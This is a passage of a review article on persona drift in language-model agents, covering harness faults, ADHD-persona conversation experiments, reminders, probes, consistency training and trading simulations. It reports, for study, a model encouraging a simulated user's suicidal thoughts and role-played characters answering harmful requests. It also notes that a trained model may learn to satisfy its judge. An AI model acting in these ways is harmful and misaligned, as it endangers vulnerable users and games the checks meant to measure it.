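# Persona drift in long-running LLM agents, and their behaviour under incentives, uncertainty and social pressure

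## What persona drift is and how it differs from other failures

Persona drift is a change, during an interaction, in how closely a language model's behaviour matches the character its developer or user intends. A model told to act as a cautious investor, a distractible student or an assistant with a particular name usually fits the description in its first replies. It has drifted if its later replies or choices fit the description worse, or better, by more than chance would explain.

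A *persona* is a character, role or set of traits, expressed in both what the model writes and what it chooses to do. Two kinds of persona can drift. An *assigned persona* comes from instructions in the prompt. The *default assistant* is the recognisable character the model shows when nobody assigns it a persona. It comes from training and is usually polite, helpful and reluctant to claim tastes of its own.

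### How a prompt sets a persona

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) traces both kinds of persona to how developers train language models. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, news articles, web forums and code. To predict a story in which two former colleagues want the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants, so it learns to continue text in the voices of many characters. In post-training, the developer feeds it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts it to make the Assistant's lines more helpful and accurate. A persona prompt draws on the wider range of characters from pre-training, making the model likely to continue in the voice of one other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains why a one-sentence instruction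 can change a model's manner so thoroughly.

The instruction usually sits in the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the production of each reply as a formula:

r_t = f(p, h_{t−1}, u_t)

Here r_t is the model's reply in round t, p is the persona instruction, h_{t−1} is the sequence of all earlier messages and replies, and u_t is the user's new message. Leaving p empty gives the default assistant. The function f is the trained model, which stays fixed throughout the conversation. The character of this particular investor or student therefore exists only in the text, and each reply depends on all of that text. The instruction p stays the same length while h grows with every round. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, the longest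 of which ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the model.

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an *agent* as a language model that uses tools in a loop. A program called the *harness* sends the model its *context*, which is all the text the model reads before its next output. The model outputs an action, such as a web search, an edit to a file or an order to buy. The harness carries out the action, adds the action and its result to the context, and sends the longer text back. An agent that plays a cautious buyer therefore sees its past purchases at every step, and one rash purchase stays in the context as an example of how this buyer behaves. When the text nears the limit of what the model can read, the harness may have the model summarise it and start again from the summary, which is called *compaction*. What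 the agent retains of its persona therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot keeps following its system prompt by having two copies talk to each other under different prompts. Within eight rounds (a round is one message from each side), the chatbot under test followed its own prompt markedly less and had begun to follow its partner's. Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to the system prompt decays. The paper was first titled *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*. The later title is more exact, because only one of the five categories of prompt concerned character, and many prompts concerned matters such as answering in French.

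### The assigned persona and the default assistant

A case from February 2026 shows how an agent can lose one kind of persona without the other. A user greeted "Paul", an always-on personal agent that ran on the model Claude Opus 4.5, and the reply referred to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the fault to the harness, which sent the persona when it opened a session but not when it resumed one. Resumed sessions therefore had the conversation history but not the instruction to be Paul. When Fraile Navarro rebuilt these conditions with the same model, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one sign of the failure, compared with none of the 20 in which the harness sent the persona on every turn. When asked who they were, affected agents typically answered that they were Claude.

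The agent had been running automatic status checks before the greeting, and 15 of them did no more damage than one, so this was hardly a gradual decline. The missing instruction did not always cause a failure. After a conversation with a human that was rich in Paul's character, none of 20 sessions failed, so the history alone could maintain the persona for a while. The case counts as drift by outcome, because the match between behaviour and persona changed during the interaction, but the cause was what the harness delivered to the model.

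Paul's persona gave way to the default assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw the same shift happen more gradually. Over long dialogues, models playing fictional characters scored less and less like those characters on personality measures, and more and more like the same model with no persona. Measurements inside a small model, Gemma 3 4B, are consistent with this. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features active when the model answered as itself, when it played an assigned role (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot, a dog) and when it wrote a story. The assigned roles shared a core of features with the default assistant that the story characters lacked. This suggests that assigning a role adds a character on top of the assistant and leaves much of the assistant in place.

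A model can also drift from its default assistant persona. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models records of real programming sessions in which nobody had assigned a character, then asked them unrelated questions. When asked for its favourite programming language, one model said it had no preference after reading meaningless filler text of the same length, but chose Python after reading the real session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like manner, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. By contrast, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that coding conversations kept three open models close to their default persona, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature drew them away from it. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Lu and colleagues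 tracked activity inside the model during chats, whereas Ding and colleagues scored its answers after sessions that could run to thousands of steps.

Published definitions of drift differ in their point of reference. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes gradual movement away from the personality that the provider specified. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as progressive divergence from an assigned role. Ding and colleagues use the term for a change in manner relative to a matched context, without assuming that the model has a lasting identity. The point of reference affects which behaviour counts as drift. For example, an agent that declares its love of Python has drifted if it was supposed to be the default assistant, but not if its system prompt describes an opinionated programmer.

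### Drift, level error and run-to-run variation

Persona drift is easy to confuse with two other faults. In an invented example, a system prompt describes a cautious buyer, a tester scores the agent's purchases for caution from 0 to 10, and real people who fit the description score about 8.

| Failure | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 8, 7, 5 at three successive points in one run | 6.7 |
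| Level error | 4, 4, 4 at three successive points in one run | 4.0 |
| Run-to-run variation | 8, 3, 9 at the same point in three identical runs | 6.7 |

*Drift* is the fall from 8 to 5 within one run, if repeated runs show it too. A *level error* is a mismatch with the persona, or with real people of that kind, that is present from the first step. A buyer with only this error is stable throughout the run but was never cautious. *Run-to-run variation* is the difference between runs with the same prompt and conditions. It arises because models usually pick each token partly at random.

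The drifting buyer and the erratic buyer have the same average, so readers cannot tell them apart if a study publishes only that figure. Averages can also hide drift when runs move in opposite directions. If one run scores 8, 7, 5 and another scores 5, 7, 8, the averages at the three points are 6.5, 7 and 6.5, which show almost no movement. Pooling different personas can hide a level error. If a simulated cautious buyer scores 4 where real people score 8, and a simulated reckless buyer scores 6 where real people score 2, the models and the people both average 5, even though the simulated cautious buyer is less cautious than the simulated reckless one. Averaging over many runs hides run-to-run variation, but that variation still affects a customer, who meets only one run. A tester can also mistake it for drift by comparing the first score from one run (8) with the last score from another (3).

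Each of these faults needs a different comparison to detect it. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) used one experiment to measure variation between conversations and another to measure change within them. Its personas were adults with different intensities of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Across separate conversations, differences between runs under identical conditions made up about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Within conversations, other models' ratings of the persona with the most intense ADHD fell from 17.5 to 14.0 on a 36-point scale between the sixth and eighteenth turns. Neither experiment compared the personas with people who have ADHD, so the study did not establish whether the personas' scores were realistic.

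To judge the level, a study needs human figures. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, built 300 simulated employees from published norms and had models rate each one's engagement, trust, creativity and sense of safety at work over six days. Most models got the direction of known relationships right, such as the one between conscientiousness and engagement, with 84.3 per cent agreement on average. Of 34 models with complete data, 26 also reproduced the human balance between lasting differences among people and daily changes within each person. The models did much worse on the spread of scores and on how one person's states rise and fall together. All the models rated the same ready-made accounts of each day, so the results show how models describe a person's state and don't establish how a model would act in that person's place.

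### Why gains, risk and other people's opinions matter

A person's behaviour can also change from day to day without a loss of character. Psychologists distinguish *traits*, which are lasting dispositions, from *states*, which fluctuate around a person's own baseline. Many now look for the stable part of personality in how behaviour varies with the situation. *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* calls this a "personality signature", and *Micro-Discipline* describes it as a set of if–then patterns, such as staying composed under routine pressure but reacting strongly to social rejection. A conversation without pressure or rejection would not reveal that pattern. Similarly, a model's description of its own persona, however convincing, does not test how the model behaves across situations.

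Three conditions bring out such patterns. An *incentive* attaches a gain or loss to a choice, such as money, points, praise or a penalty. *Uncertainty* means that the chooser can't know the outcome in advance, whether or not the odds are known. *Social pressure* comes from other people or agents whose opinions, votes or requests push the chooser towards a different answer even though the facts haven't changed. The cautious buyer might face a discount that ends in an hour, a seller without reviews, and a friend who says it would be miserly to hesitate.

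Models often describe themselves in character but don't behave that way. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that rewards and punishes risk and a test of whether the model drops its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagrees. Prompting for an agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but barely changed how much the model yielded to the user (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). For most of the 12 models in the behavioural tests, the links between self-reported traits and behaviour ran in the same direction as in humans no more often than chance. The largest Qwen model was a clear exception, matching the human direction 82 per cent of the time, so the gap may narrow in stronger models.

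Records of ordinary work show a similar gap for models' own default characters. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 recorded agent runs and derived behavioural traits from a balanced sample of them. Models' self-reported extraversion was almost unrelated to how energetic their language was at work (a correlation of 0.07). This may be partly because being energetic and being extraverted are similar but not the same, but a questionnaire is still a poor substitute for observing the agent's behaviour.

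These conditions also complicate the definition of drift. A cautious buyer who has just lost money to a fraudulent seller may well become more cautious, so a rise in the buyer's caution score from 8 to 9 would be true to character. A score that never moved, whatever happened, would be suspect. Drift should therefore be measured against what a person of that description would do after the same events.

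### Who depends on a stable persona

Persona drift most directly affects researchers who simulate people. In negotiation, trust and group opinion, each step builds on the last. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues argue that if a simulated participant changes character halfway, the resulting pattern is an artefact of the model and reveals nothing about society. Leins and colleagues give the example of a usability test, whose results become meaningless when a simulated beginner starts to answer like an expert. Level errors can distort a simulation before any drift occurs. In an interview study that Leins and colleagues cite, teachers who had tutored simulated students found the students' language uniformly too sophisticated for real learners.

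Firms that deploy named agents may not notice when an agent loses its persona. When Fraile Navarro's test messages did not address Paul by name, all ten agents without the persona instruction replied normally, then identified themselves as Claude when asked. The original delivery software would also have silently discarded 9 of the 37 failed replies, leaving the user with no answer. Drift in the default assistant causes practical problems too. Ding and colleagues found that after a long coding session, some models broke simple format rules in ordinary chat and wrote at greater length, which can break a program that expects a bare command. However, a change in manner does not prove that the work has got worse. The same sessions made tool calls more accurate when the model continued the same task, probably because the history held useful information.

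In tutoring systems, the persona is the product. A "Socratic" tutor, which teaches by asking questions, loses its teaching value once it starts giving answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas faded faster when users brought tasks to be done than when the conversation revolved around the character, which suggests that a tutor's persona may be especially prone to fading. Drift can do more harm in companion systems. Lu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B talk to another model that played a distressed user. Llama moved steadily away from its default assistant character and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Drift from an assigned persona back toward the default assistant can make a model safer. In the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models playing fictional characters at first complied with harmful requests more often than the default assistant did, but refused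 more of them as the persona faded.

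## Conversation experiments with an assigned character

The most direct way to look for persona drift is to give a model a character, let it talk, and score the character at several points in the conversation. The scores come either from the model's own answers to a questionnaire or from a *judge model*, a language model that reads the conversation and scores the other model's output. The two methods can give very different results for the same conversation.

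### Self-reports and observed behaviour

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, a clinical instrument with a self-report form and a parallel form for an observer. Twelve of the items make up an index from 0 to 36, and a higher score means stronger symptoms. The researchers wrote adult personas of high, moderate and low intensity from the diagnostic criteria for ADHD, and added a default condition with no persona. In the main version of the prompt, the high and moderate personas differ almost only in their adverbs. For example, the high-intensity adult "frequently" struggles to pay attention, while the moderate one "sometimes" does.

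Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, played the personas. In each run of the first experiment, the model wrote a single account of a typical workday and then filled in the self-report form. Three judge models rated the account on the observer form without seeing the persona prompt. Over 3,473 runs, the high-intensity persona averaged 29.0 on self-report and 20.0 from the judges, while the low-intensity persona averaged 1.2 and 0.4. The models could therefore produce clearly different characters at the start.

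The second experiment consisted of 1,370 conversations of 18 turns. Another model acted as the conversation partner, with instructions to ask simple, open questions and add no opinions or ideas of its own. At turns 6, 12 and 18 the persona model completed the self-report form, and the judges rated all the turns so far.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Judges, turn 6 | Judges, turn 18 |
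|---|---|---|---|---|
| High intensity | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate intensity | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low intensity | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None (default) | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Self-reports hardly changed, but the judges' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-intensity persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. The standard deviation of the ratings across runs of the high-intensity persona also rose, from 2.5 to 3.9. The change in ratings varied widely between models. With the high-intensity persona, ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 4.8 for Llama, but only 1.6 for Claude and 1.3 for Gemini. With the moderate persona, Gemini's rating rose slightly.

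A model can go on describing a character that it has largely stopped showing because the persona prompt stays in the context throughout the conversation. The prompt lists inattention, restlessness and interrupting, and the questionnaire covers ADHD symptoms, so the model can fill it in correctly by drawing on the prompt. A question about what happened after lunch doesn't mention these traits, so to stay in character the model has to bring up a missed deadline or a half-finished report unasked. Its nearest examples of how the character talks are its own latest replies, which may already show the traits only mildly.

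Self-report and behaviour were only loosely connected in the default condition. Models with no persona gave themselves about 15 points, nearly as many as models playing the moderate persona, although the judges saw almost no symptoms in what they wrote. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that human self-reports and observer reports of adult ADHD also agree only moderately, partly because people know about inner states that others can't see. That could explain a constant gap between self-reports and observer reports, but not why the gap for the high-intensity persona grew from 10.7 points to 14.4.

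To check the judges, five psychologists rated 20 of the narratives without knowing the personas. Their average ratings closely matched the judges' (an agreement of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). But in the long conversations, agreement among the judges fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. The absolute scores also depend heavily on the choice of judges. For the high-intensity persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average score of 19.0 and GPT 5.1 gave an average of 10.0.

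### A steeper fall in a longer experiment

In September 2026, Leins and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, used a different set-up, in which the persona was a student with high- or moderate-intensity ADHD telling a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played the student in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, 14 of them the friend's. The same four models scored the conversations on an 18-item observer scale from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without an intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

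That is a loss of 72 per cent of the starting score, compared with 20 per cent for the high-intensity persona in the earlier experiment. Much of the difference is probably because Leins and colleagues had judges rate each four-turn segment separately, while Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had them rate everything up to that point, so the strong early turns still counted at the end.

Suppose that three successive stretches of a conversation would score 18, 12 and 6 if judges rated them one at a time. Judges who average over all the text so far would give 18, 15 and 12, and half of the fall would disappear. The same arithmetic works backwards. If M_k is the average over the first k stretches, the score of stretch k alone is:

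x_k = k·M_k − (k−1)·M_{k−1}

The high-intensity persona scored 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 at the three checkpoints. If the judges averaged over equal stretches of the conversation, the scores for the individual stretches were 17.5, 13.1 and 11.4, a fall of 35 per cent instead of 20. If the judges instead kept giving credit for a symptom because it had come up once near the beginning, the underlying fall was larger still. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues mention averaging as a possible explanation for the decline itself, but averaging alone cannot produce one, because the average would have stayed the same if the later turns had shown symptoms as strongly as the early ones.

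This explains only part of the difference. The starting point also matters, because Leins and colleagues took their first reading at turn 4, just before the steepest drop. Their fitted curve falls by about 2.4 points per segment from turn 8 onwards, which accounts for roughly 12 of the 20 points lost, so the other 8 must have been lost between turns 4 and 8. A study that starts measuring at turn 6 misses some of that early drop, and one that stops at turn 18 misses the last ten turns. The models, scale, role and partner's instructions also differed, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

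### Persona reminders

The September experiment mainly tested *persona reminders*, pieces of text that repeat or refer back to the persona during the conversation. Leins and colleagues compared three kinds. The first repeated the full persona prompt. The second was a fixed two-sentence message telling the model to remember its persona and let it show naturally. The third was written by a separate monitor model, which received the persona, the last four messages and a table comparing the student's current score on each symptom with the score in the first segment. The monitor then wrote two to four sentences of instruction about the behaviour that had faded or become too strong.

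The timing of the reminders also varied. Fixed reminders came after the second, fourth and sixth segments. Triggered reminders came only when the score had moved by more than about 4.3 points from its value in the first segment. The monitor's instructions were always triggered. Each reminder or instruction stayed in the persona model's context for its next reply only.

| Reminder | First segment | Last segment | Cut in the rate of decline after turn 8 |
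|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction for the faded behaviour, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All the reminders slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The percentages cover only the period after turn 8, when reminders could first take effect, so they exclude the steep early drop. This is why conversations whose decline slowed by 87 per cent still lost more than a quarter of their starting score. For the moderate-intensity student, the two-sentence reminders had no statistically reliable effect.

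Under the fixed schedule, the scores alternately fell and rose. With the full persona, they fell by an average of 5.2 points from one segment to the next when there was no reminder between them, and rose by 0.8 when there was one. The early drop accounts for part of the 5.2-point fall, but the pattern is consistent with a reminder whose effect wears off soon after it leaves the context. The pattern also makes the final scores in the fixed conditions look better, because the last segment always began just after a reminder. If a product reminded its agent on the same schedule, the agent's character would be weaker half of the time.

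Triggered timing gave no overall advantage over the fixed schedule (a difference of 0.11 points per segment, well within chance). The trigger was not very selective. Scores in untreated conversations fell by an average of about 8 points between the first two segments, almost twice the threshold, so most conversations set off the trigger early and kept doing so. The typical conversation with triggered two-sentence reminders received the maximum of five, whereas the fixed schedule used three. A looser threshold, or one set after the early drop, might do better. Leins and colleagues conclude that monitoring is more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it.

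The tailored instructions have a large advantage, but it isn't clear which part of them produced it, because they gave the model fresh wording, information about the current situation and feedback from the judges all at once. Repeating the full persona or the short reminder five times instead of three did not close the gap, although those conversations came from separate runs. The monitor also received scores on the same symptoms that the judges would rate next, so it could steer the student towards a better score without making the student more convincing. Its target was the student's own behaviour in the first segment, so if the student began by exaggerating the symptoms, the instructions kept the exaggeration going.

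### How much of the fall is drift?

A symptom score can fall even if the model is still playing the character as well as before. Someone who has just told a friend about lost homework, a missed bus and daydreaming in maths has little reason to repeat it ten minutes later. In the September experiment, the friend's instructions kept the conversation on lectures, group work and homework for all 28 turns. The judges rated each segment only on the evidence in it, and each segment contained only two replies from the student. A symptom that didn't come up in those replies would tend to score low, even if the student had described it vividly just before.

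The partner may also have reduced the symptoms. In the January experiment, it asked neutral questions and introduced nothing new. It never interrupted the persona, bored it, or gave it a dull task to put off, so some of the behaviour described in the prompt had little chance to appear. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues name both topic drift and the neutral partner as possible causes of the falling scores.

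Some of the evidence points to a change in the model. Reminders raised scores again late in the conversation, so the topic still left room for symptoms to appear. But a reminder also tells the model to show symptoms, and it may then show more of them than a real student would at that moment. The differences between models are harder to explain by the set-up alone. GPT 5.1's scores fell more than three times as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, with the same personas and the same instructions for the partner. Even so, each model helped to write its own conversation, and one of them may have run through the obvious material sooner.

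Neither team had people with ADHD hold the same conversation and had the same judges score it segment by segment, so we don't know how the scores should change over time. If the scores of real students fell from 27 to 20 over 28 turns, a model that fell to 8 would have drifted by about 12 points, and a model that stayed at 27 would be about 7 points too high. The two experiments show that visible symptoms decline, but not how much of the decline is a failure to stay in character.

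### The same questions after long dialogues

One way to avoid the problem of exhausted topics is to ask the model the same question at different points in a dialogue. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did this with eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. For each of seven models, they generated dialogues with 102 user messages. Half of the dialogues were interviews about the character's life and opinions. The others used questions that real users had asked chatbots, such as requests for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The researchers then cut each dialogue at ten points, from no history to the full length, and added test questions after each cut. They left the test answers out of the dialogue so that one test could not influence another.

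Answers to questions about the character's own experiences and expertise were worse after every length of history than with no history, and they declined over both kinds of dialogue. The researchers also had a judge model rate the replies within the dialogues for knowledge, style and staying in character. These ratings were reliably worse by round 7 in the dialogues about everyday tasks and never recovered, while in the interviews they were reliably worse only in the last rounds. A request for a recipe gives the model less opportunity to portray a character than a question about the character's childhood, which could lower the ratings for task dialogues in general. This could not easily explain why the ratings kept falling, because the researchers ran each dialogue with the questions in two different orders.

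The personality measures mentioned earlier drifted, whereas the self-reports in the ADHD experiment stayed steady. Differences in method may explain this. The dialogues were much longer, and the personality test was an interview with open questions, so the judge could react to the manner of an answer as well as its content. The prompts also differed. An ADHD prompt lists the symptoms that the questionnaire asks about, but a prompt describing a conceited hunter does not state how agreeable or conscientious he is. The model has to infer these traits from the character each time, which leaves more room for the conversation history to influence the answer.

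The characters' vocabulary also becomes more like the default assistant's. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a data-mining tool to find word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from those of the same model without a persona. At the start, the hunter Gaston used words like "Magnificent", while the default assistant used phrases like "As an AI". After the full dialogues, they found 41 per cent fewer distinguishing patterns.

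#### Instruction following

Models follow ordinary instructions less well when they play a character. With no conversation history, the characters did worse than the default assistant on general tasks such as converting a decimal number to binary, but they caught up over the course of the interviews. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute this to the persona fading rather than to better role-playing. In the dialogues about everyday tasks, the characters' answers at first improved and later got worse. The default assistant's answers got worse over the same rounds, so this later decline looks like a general weakness with long histories. Without a no-persona condition, it could easily have been mistaken for drift.

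These results on general tasks rest on a weak measure. When one of the researchers compared 50 of the judge's preferences with their own, agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect), partly because both answers were often equally good. A second test used a program instead of the judge to check exact requirements, such as including at least four different coordinating conjunctions. The characters were again less accurate than the default assistant in most rounds, but most of the changes over the dialogue could be due to chance. The evidence that playing a character lowers performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that this effect disappears as the dialogue goes on.

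#### Safety

The safety test used pairs of questions that look alike but differ in intent, such as how to kill a computer process and how to kill a neighbour. The judge agreed almost perfectly with the human check (0.96) on which answers were refusals. This test is the source of the tendency described earlier, that characters refuse more harmful requests as they fade. With no conversation history, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat responded to a question about causing a painful death with remarks on pressure points. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused. Across models, the characters' refusal rates ended up level with or above the default assistant's.

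On average, the characters faded towards the default assistant, but this did not hold for every kind of behaviour. Their refusals of harmless questions rose over the interviews and fell over the task dialogues. The characters refused more of these questions than the default assistant did, so the rise in the interviews took them further from it. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, initially gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but refused the same request after the full interview.

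#### Larger models

The larger models in each family kept their characters better, though even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model tested, lost a significant part of them. In an earlier paper, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, however, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) reported that larger models drifted more. They compared nine models, from Qwen2 7B to Llama 3.1 405B, by having pairs of agents discuss 36 personal questions from a study of human conversation, about topics such as regrets, friendship and death. They also concluded that assigning a persona might not help prevent drift.

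The two findings may concern different things. In their comparison of model sizes, Choi and colleagues gave the models no persona, so the larger models could not have lost an assigned one. The small models often talked about being an AI, whereas the typical topics of the large models included embarrassing memories and relationships with a mother. The large models seem to have improvised a human life more readily, and they had no prompt to keep the improvised character consistent. Both speakers in these conversations were also models, so each could influence how the other changed. Luz de Araujo and colleagues criticise this type of design because it does not separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of the partner.

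### Probes outside the conversation

A *probe* is a fixed question put to the model at a chosen point to measure its persona. Asking it in the middle of a conversation can alter the persona, since a question about values also reminds the model that it has them. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, avoided this by making a separate call to the same model, with the same persona prompt and history, and keeping the answer out of the conversation. They asked three questions at intervals: which values guide the persona's decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of life.

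They scored the answers without a judge. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings give arrows that point in similar directions. If A_0 is the answer before the conversation, A_t the answer after turn t, and E the embedding, the drift score is:

Drift_t = 1 − cos(E(A_0), E(A_t))

The score is 0 when both arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It takes little compute, is repeatable, and doesn't depend on a judge model's ratings. However, it measures only how far an answer has moved, not whether the new answer suits the character less. A worried client who feels calmer after receiving good advice would score as having drifted, and so would a client who gives the same answer but mentions something from the conversation.

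Luo and Laban used the score to compare two ways of presenting the conversation history to a model playing a client who seeks advice. Chat models learn in training to treat some messages as the user's and others as their own. If a program gives two models the same labelled transcript of their conversation, the client can see the adviser's messages labelled as its own. Luo and Laban instead stored each speaker's name and relabelled the history for each model, so that it always saw its own messages as its own.

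The relabelling reduced GPT-4o-mini's drift scores on all three questions, by between 0.02 and 0.04. The largest effect was on the question about stress (0.75 standard deviations, moderate to large). For DeepSeek V3.2, the answers about motivation did not reliably change. Relabelling had a much clearer effect on *echoing*, where a speaker takes on its partner's role. Human readers found echoing in between 9 and 82 per cent of conversations with the ordinary transcript, depending on which models were talking, and in none with the relabelled history. The persona prompts were identical in both conditions, so when a model playing a client starts giving advice, the cause may be how the software labels the conversation history. Researchers who pair two models need to rule this out before they attribute a model's loss of character to the length of the conversation.

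### Training for consistency

Prompts and relabelled histories leave the model itself unchanged. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model to stay in character as a patient in counselling, a student or a partner for casual conversation. They argue that ordinary post-training makes these roles harder to play because it rewards a helpful and cheerful manner. For example, a simulated patient with depression may seem cured after a single kind remark. Reminding the model of its role at every step and trying again whenever it dropped the role did not remove such inconsistencies.

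Abdulhai and colleagues measured consistency in three ways, each with a judge model that answers yes (1) or no (0). The simplest compares every reply with the persona prompt:

C = (1/T) · Σ J(P, r_t)

T is the number of replies, P the prompt, r_t the reply at turn t, and J the judge's answer, so C is the share of replies that fit the prompt. The second measure compares each reply with all the earlier ones, and a single contradiction gives a score of zero. For the third, the judge uses the dialogue so far to infer how the character would answer a set of questions, and compares these answers with those implied by the prompt. This can detect when a socially anxious patient gradually comes to sound fond of crowds without contradicting an earlier sentence.

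The researchers then used these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model produced a reply, the judge scored it in light of the whole dialogue, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55 per cent, but it requires access to the model's weights and considerable computing power. That is one reason Leins and colleagues looked for a remedy that works through the prompt.

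Training reduced inconsistency, but not necessarily drift. C is an average over the whole conversation, so it cannot show whether training corrected a level error, drift, or both. The reward and the final test also relied on the same kind of model judgement, so the trained patient may have partly learned what satisfies a judge. The researchers had validated the measures against human ratings, which makes this less worrying but does not rule it out. The final test used new conversations with existing personas, so it gives little indication of how the model would play an unfamiliar character.

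Simulated people can also be too consistent. The second measure penalises a patient who changes their mind after a good session, because the change contradicts earlier statements. Only comparison with human conversations can show whether a simulated person changes at the right moments. Leins and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which Scarlatos and colleagues compared simulated students with real tutoring dialogues. Students created by prompting alone resembled the real ones poorly, and trained ones did better but were still limited.

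## Trading simulations with gains and losses

In the conversation experiments, the character had nothing to gain or lose, and another model usually had to judge whether it had changed. A simulated market removes both problems. The agent gains or loses simulated money as it buys, sells or waits, and a program measures how far each choice is from a target number. For example, if a researcher decides that a cautious investor should keep everything in cash, an agent with 60 per cent in cash is 40 percentage points off target, however cautious its explanations sound.

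The number's validity depends on how well it reflects the persona, and another researcher might expect the same cautious investor to own some bonds. A fund can also look riskier at the end of a run because the agent has changed, market prices have moved, or purchases have accumulated.

### Cash targets in FinPersona-Bench

*FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with a single asset. The simulation generates the asset's *fundamental value* (what it is really worth) and then derives a market price from it. Agents see the price and indicators such as moving averages, trading volume and a news score, but never the fundamental value. The researchers therefore know every day whether the asset is underpriced or overpriced, which nobody knows for certain in a real market.

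The market comes in three versions, each lasting 200 trading days. In the flat version, the price fluctuates around the value without a trend. In the crash version, the value declines for 80 days and panic then pushes the price below it. In the bubble version, the price climbs far above the value.

Safder and colleagues had eighteen models, from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 down to small open models such as Gemma 3 4B, play three investors. The cautious investor had a cash target of 100 per cent, the balanced one 50 per cent and the aggressive one 20 per cent. The researchers based the personality descriptions on Myers-Briggs types, which they used as a convenient vocabulary and not as a valid personality test. Each day the model chose to buy, sell or hold, named an amount and gave a short reason.

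Half of the agents also received a persona reminder after each day's market data. The cautious investor's reminder told it to protect its capital and avoid volatility. The aggressive investor's reminder told it to buy when the trend is up, sell when the trend breaks, and chase big wins.

The adherence score for the flat market is the average distance from the cash target:

MAS = (1/T) · Σ |C_t − C_ideal|

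T is the number of days, C_t the share of the portfolio in cash on day t, and C_ideal the target share. A lower score means better adherence, despite the metric's name. A cautious investor with 100, 80 and 60 per cent in cash on three successive days scores 0.2, and so does one with 80 per cent on all three, so the score does not distinguish drift from a constant error.

Reminders lowered the score from 0.391 to 0.342, a small but statistically significant improvement. In the crash, they reduced the *maximum drawdown*, the largest loss from a previous peak, from 26.2 to 22.9 per cent. But in the bubble, the share of decisions that made sense given the hidden value fell from 85.9 to 78.4 per cent with reminders.

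The averages for the flat market conceal a sharp split between the profiles:

| Investor | Cash target | Models that reminders brought closer to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 17 of 18 |
| Balanced | 50% | 11 of 18 |
| Aggressive | 20% | 2 of 18 |

### How a reminder can make behaviour worse

For the aggressive investor, reminders increased the distance from the target by up to 156 per cent, depending on the model. Safder and colleagues attribute this to overactivity, saying that the instruction to trade decisively makes the agent trade even when it has no reason to.

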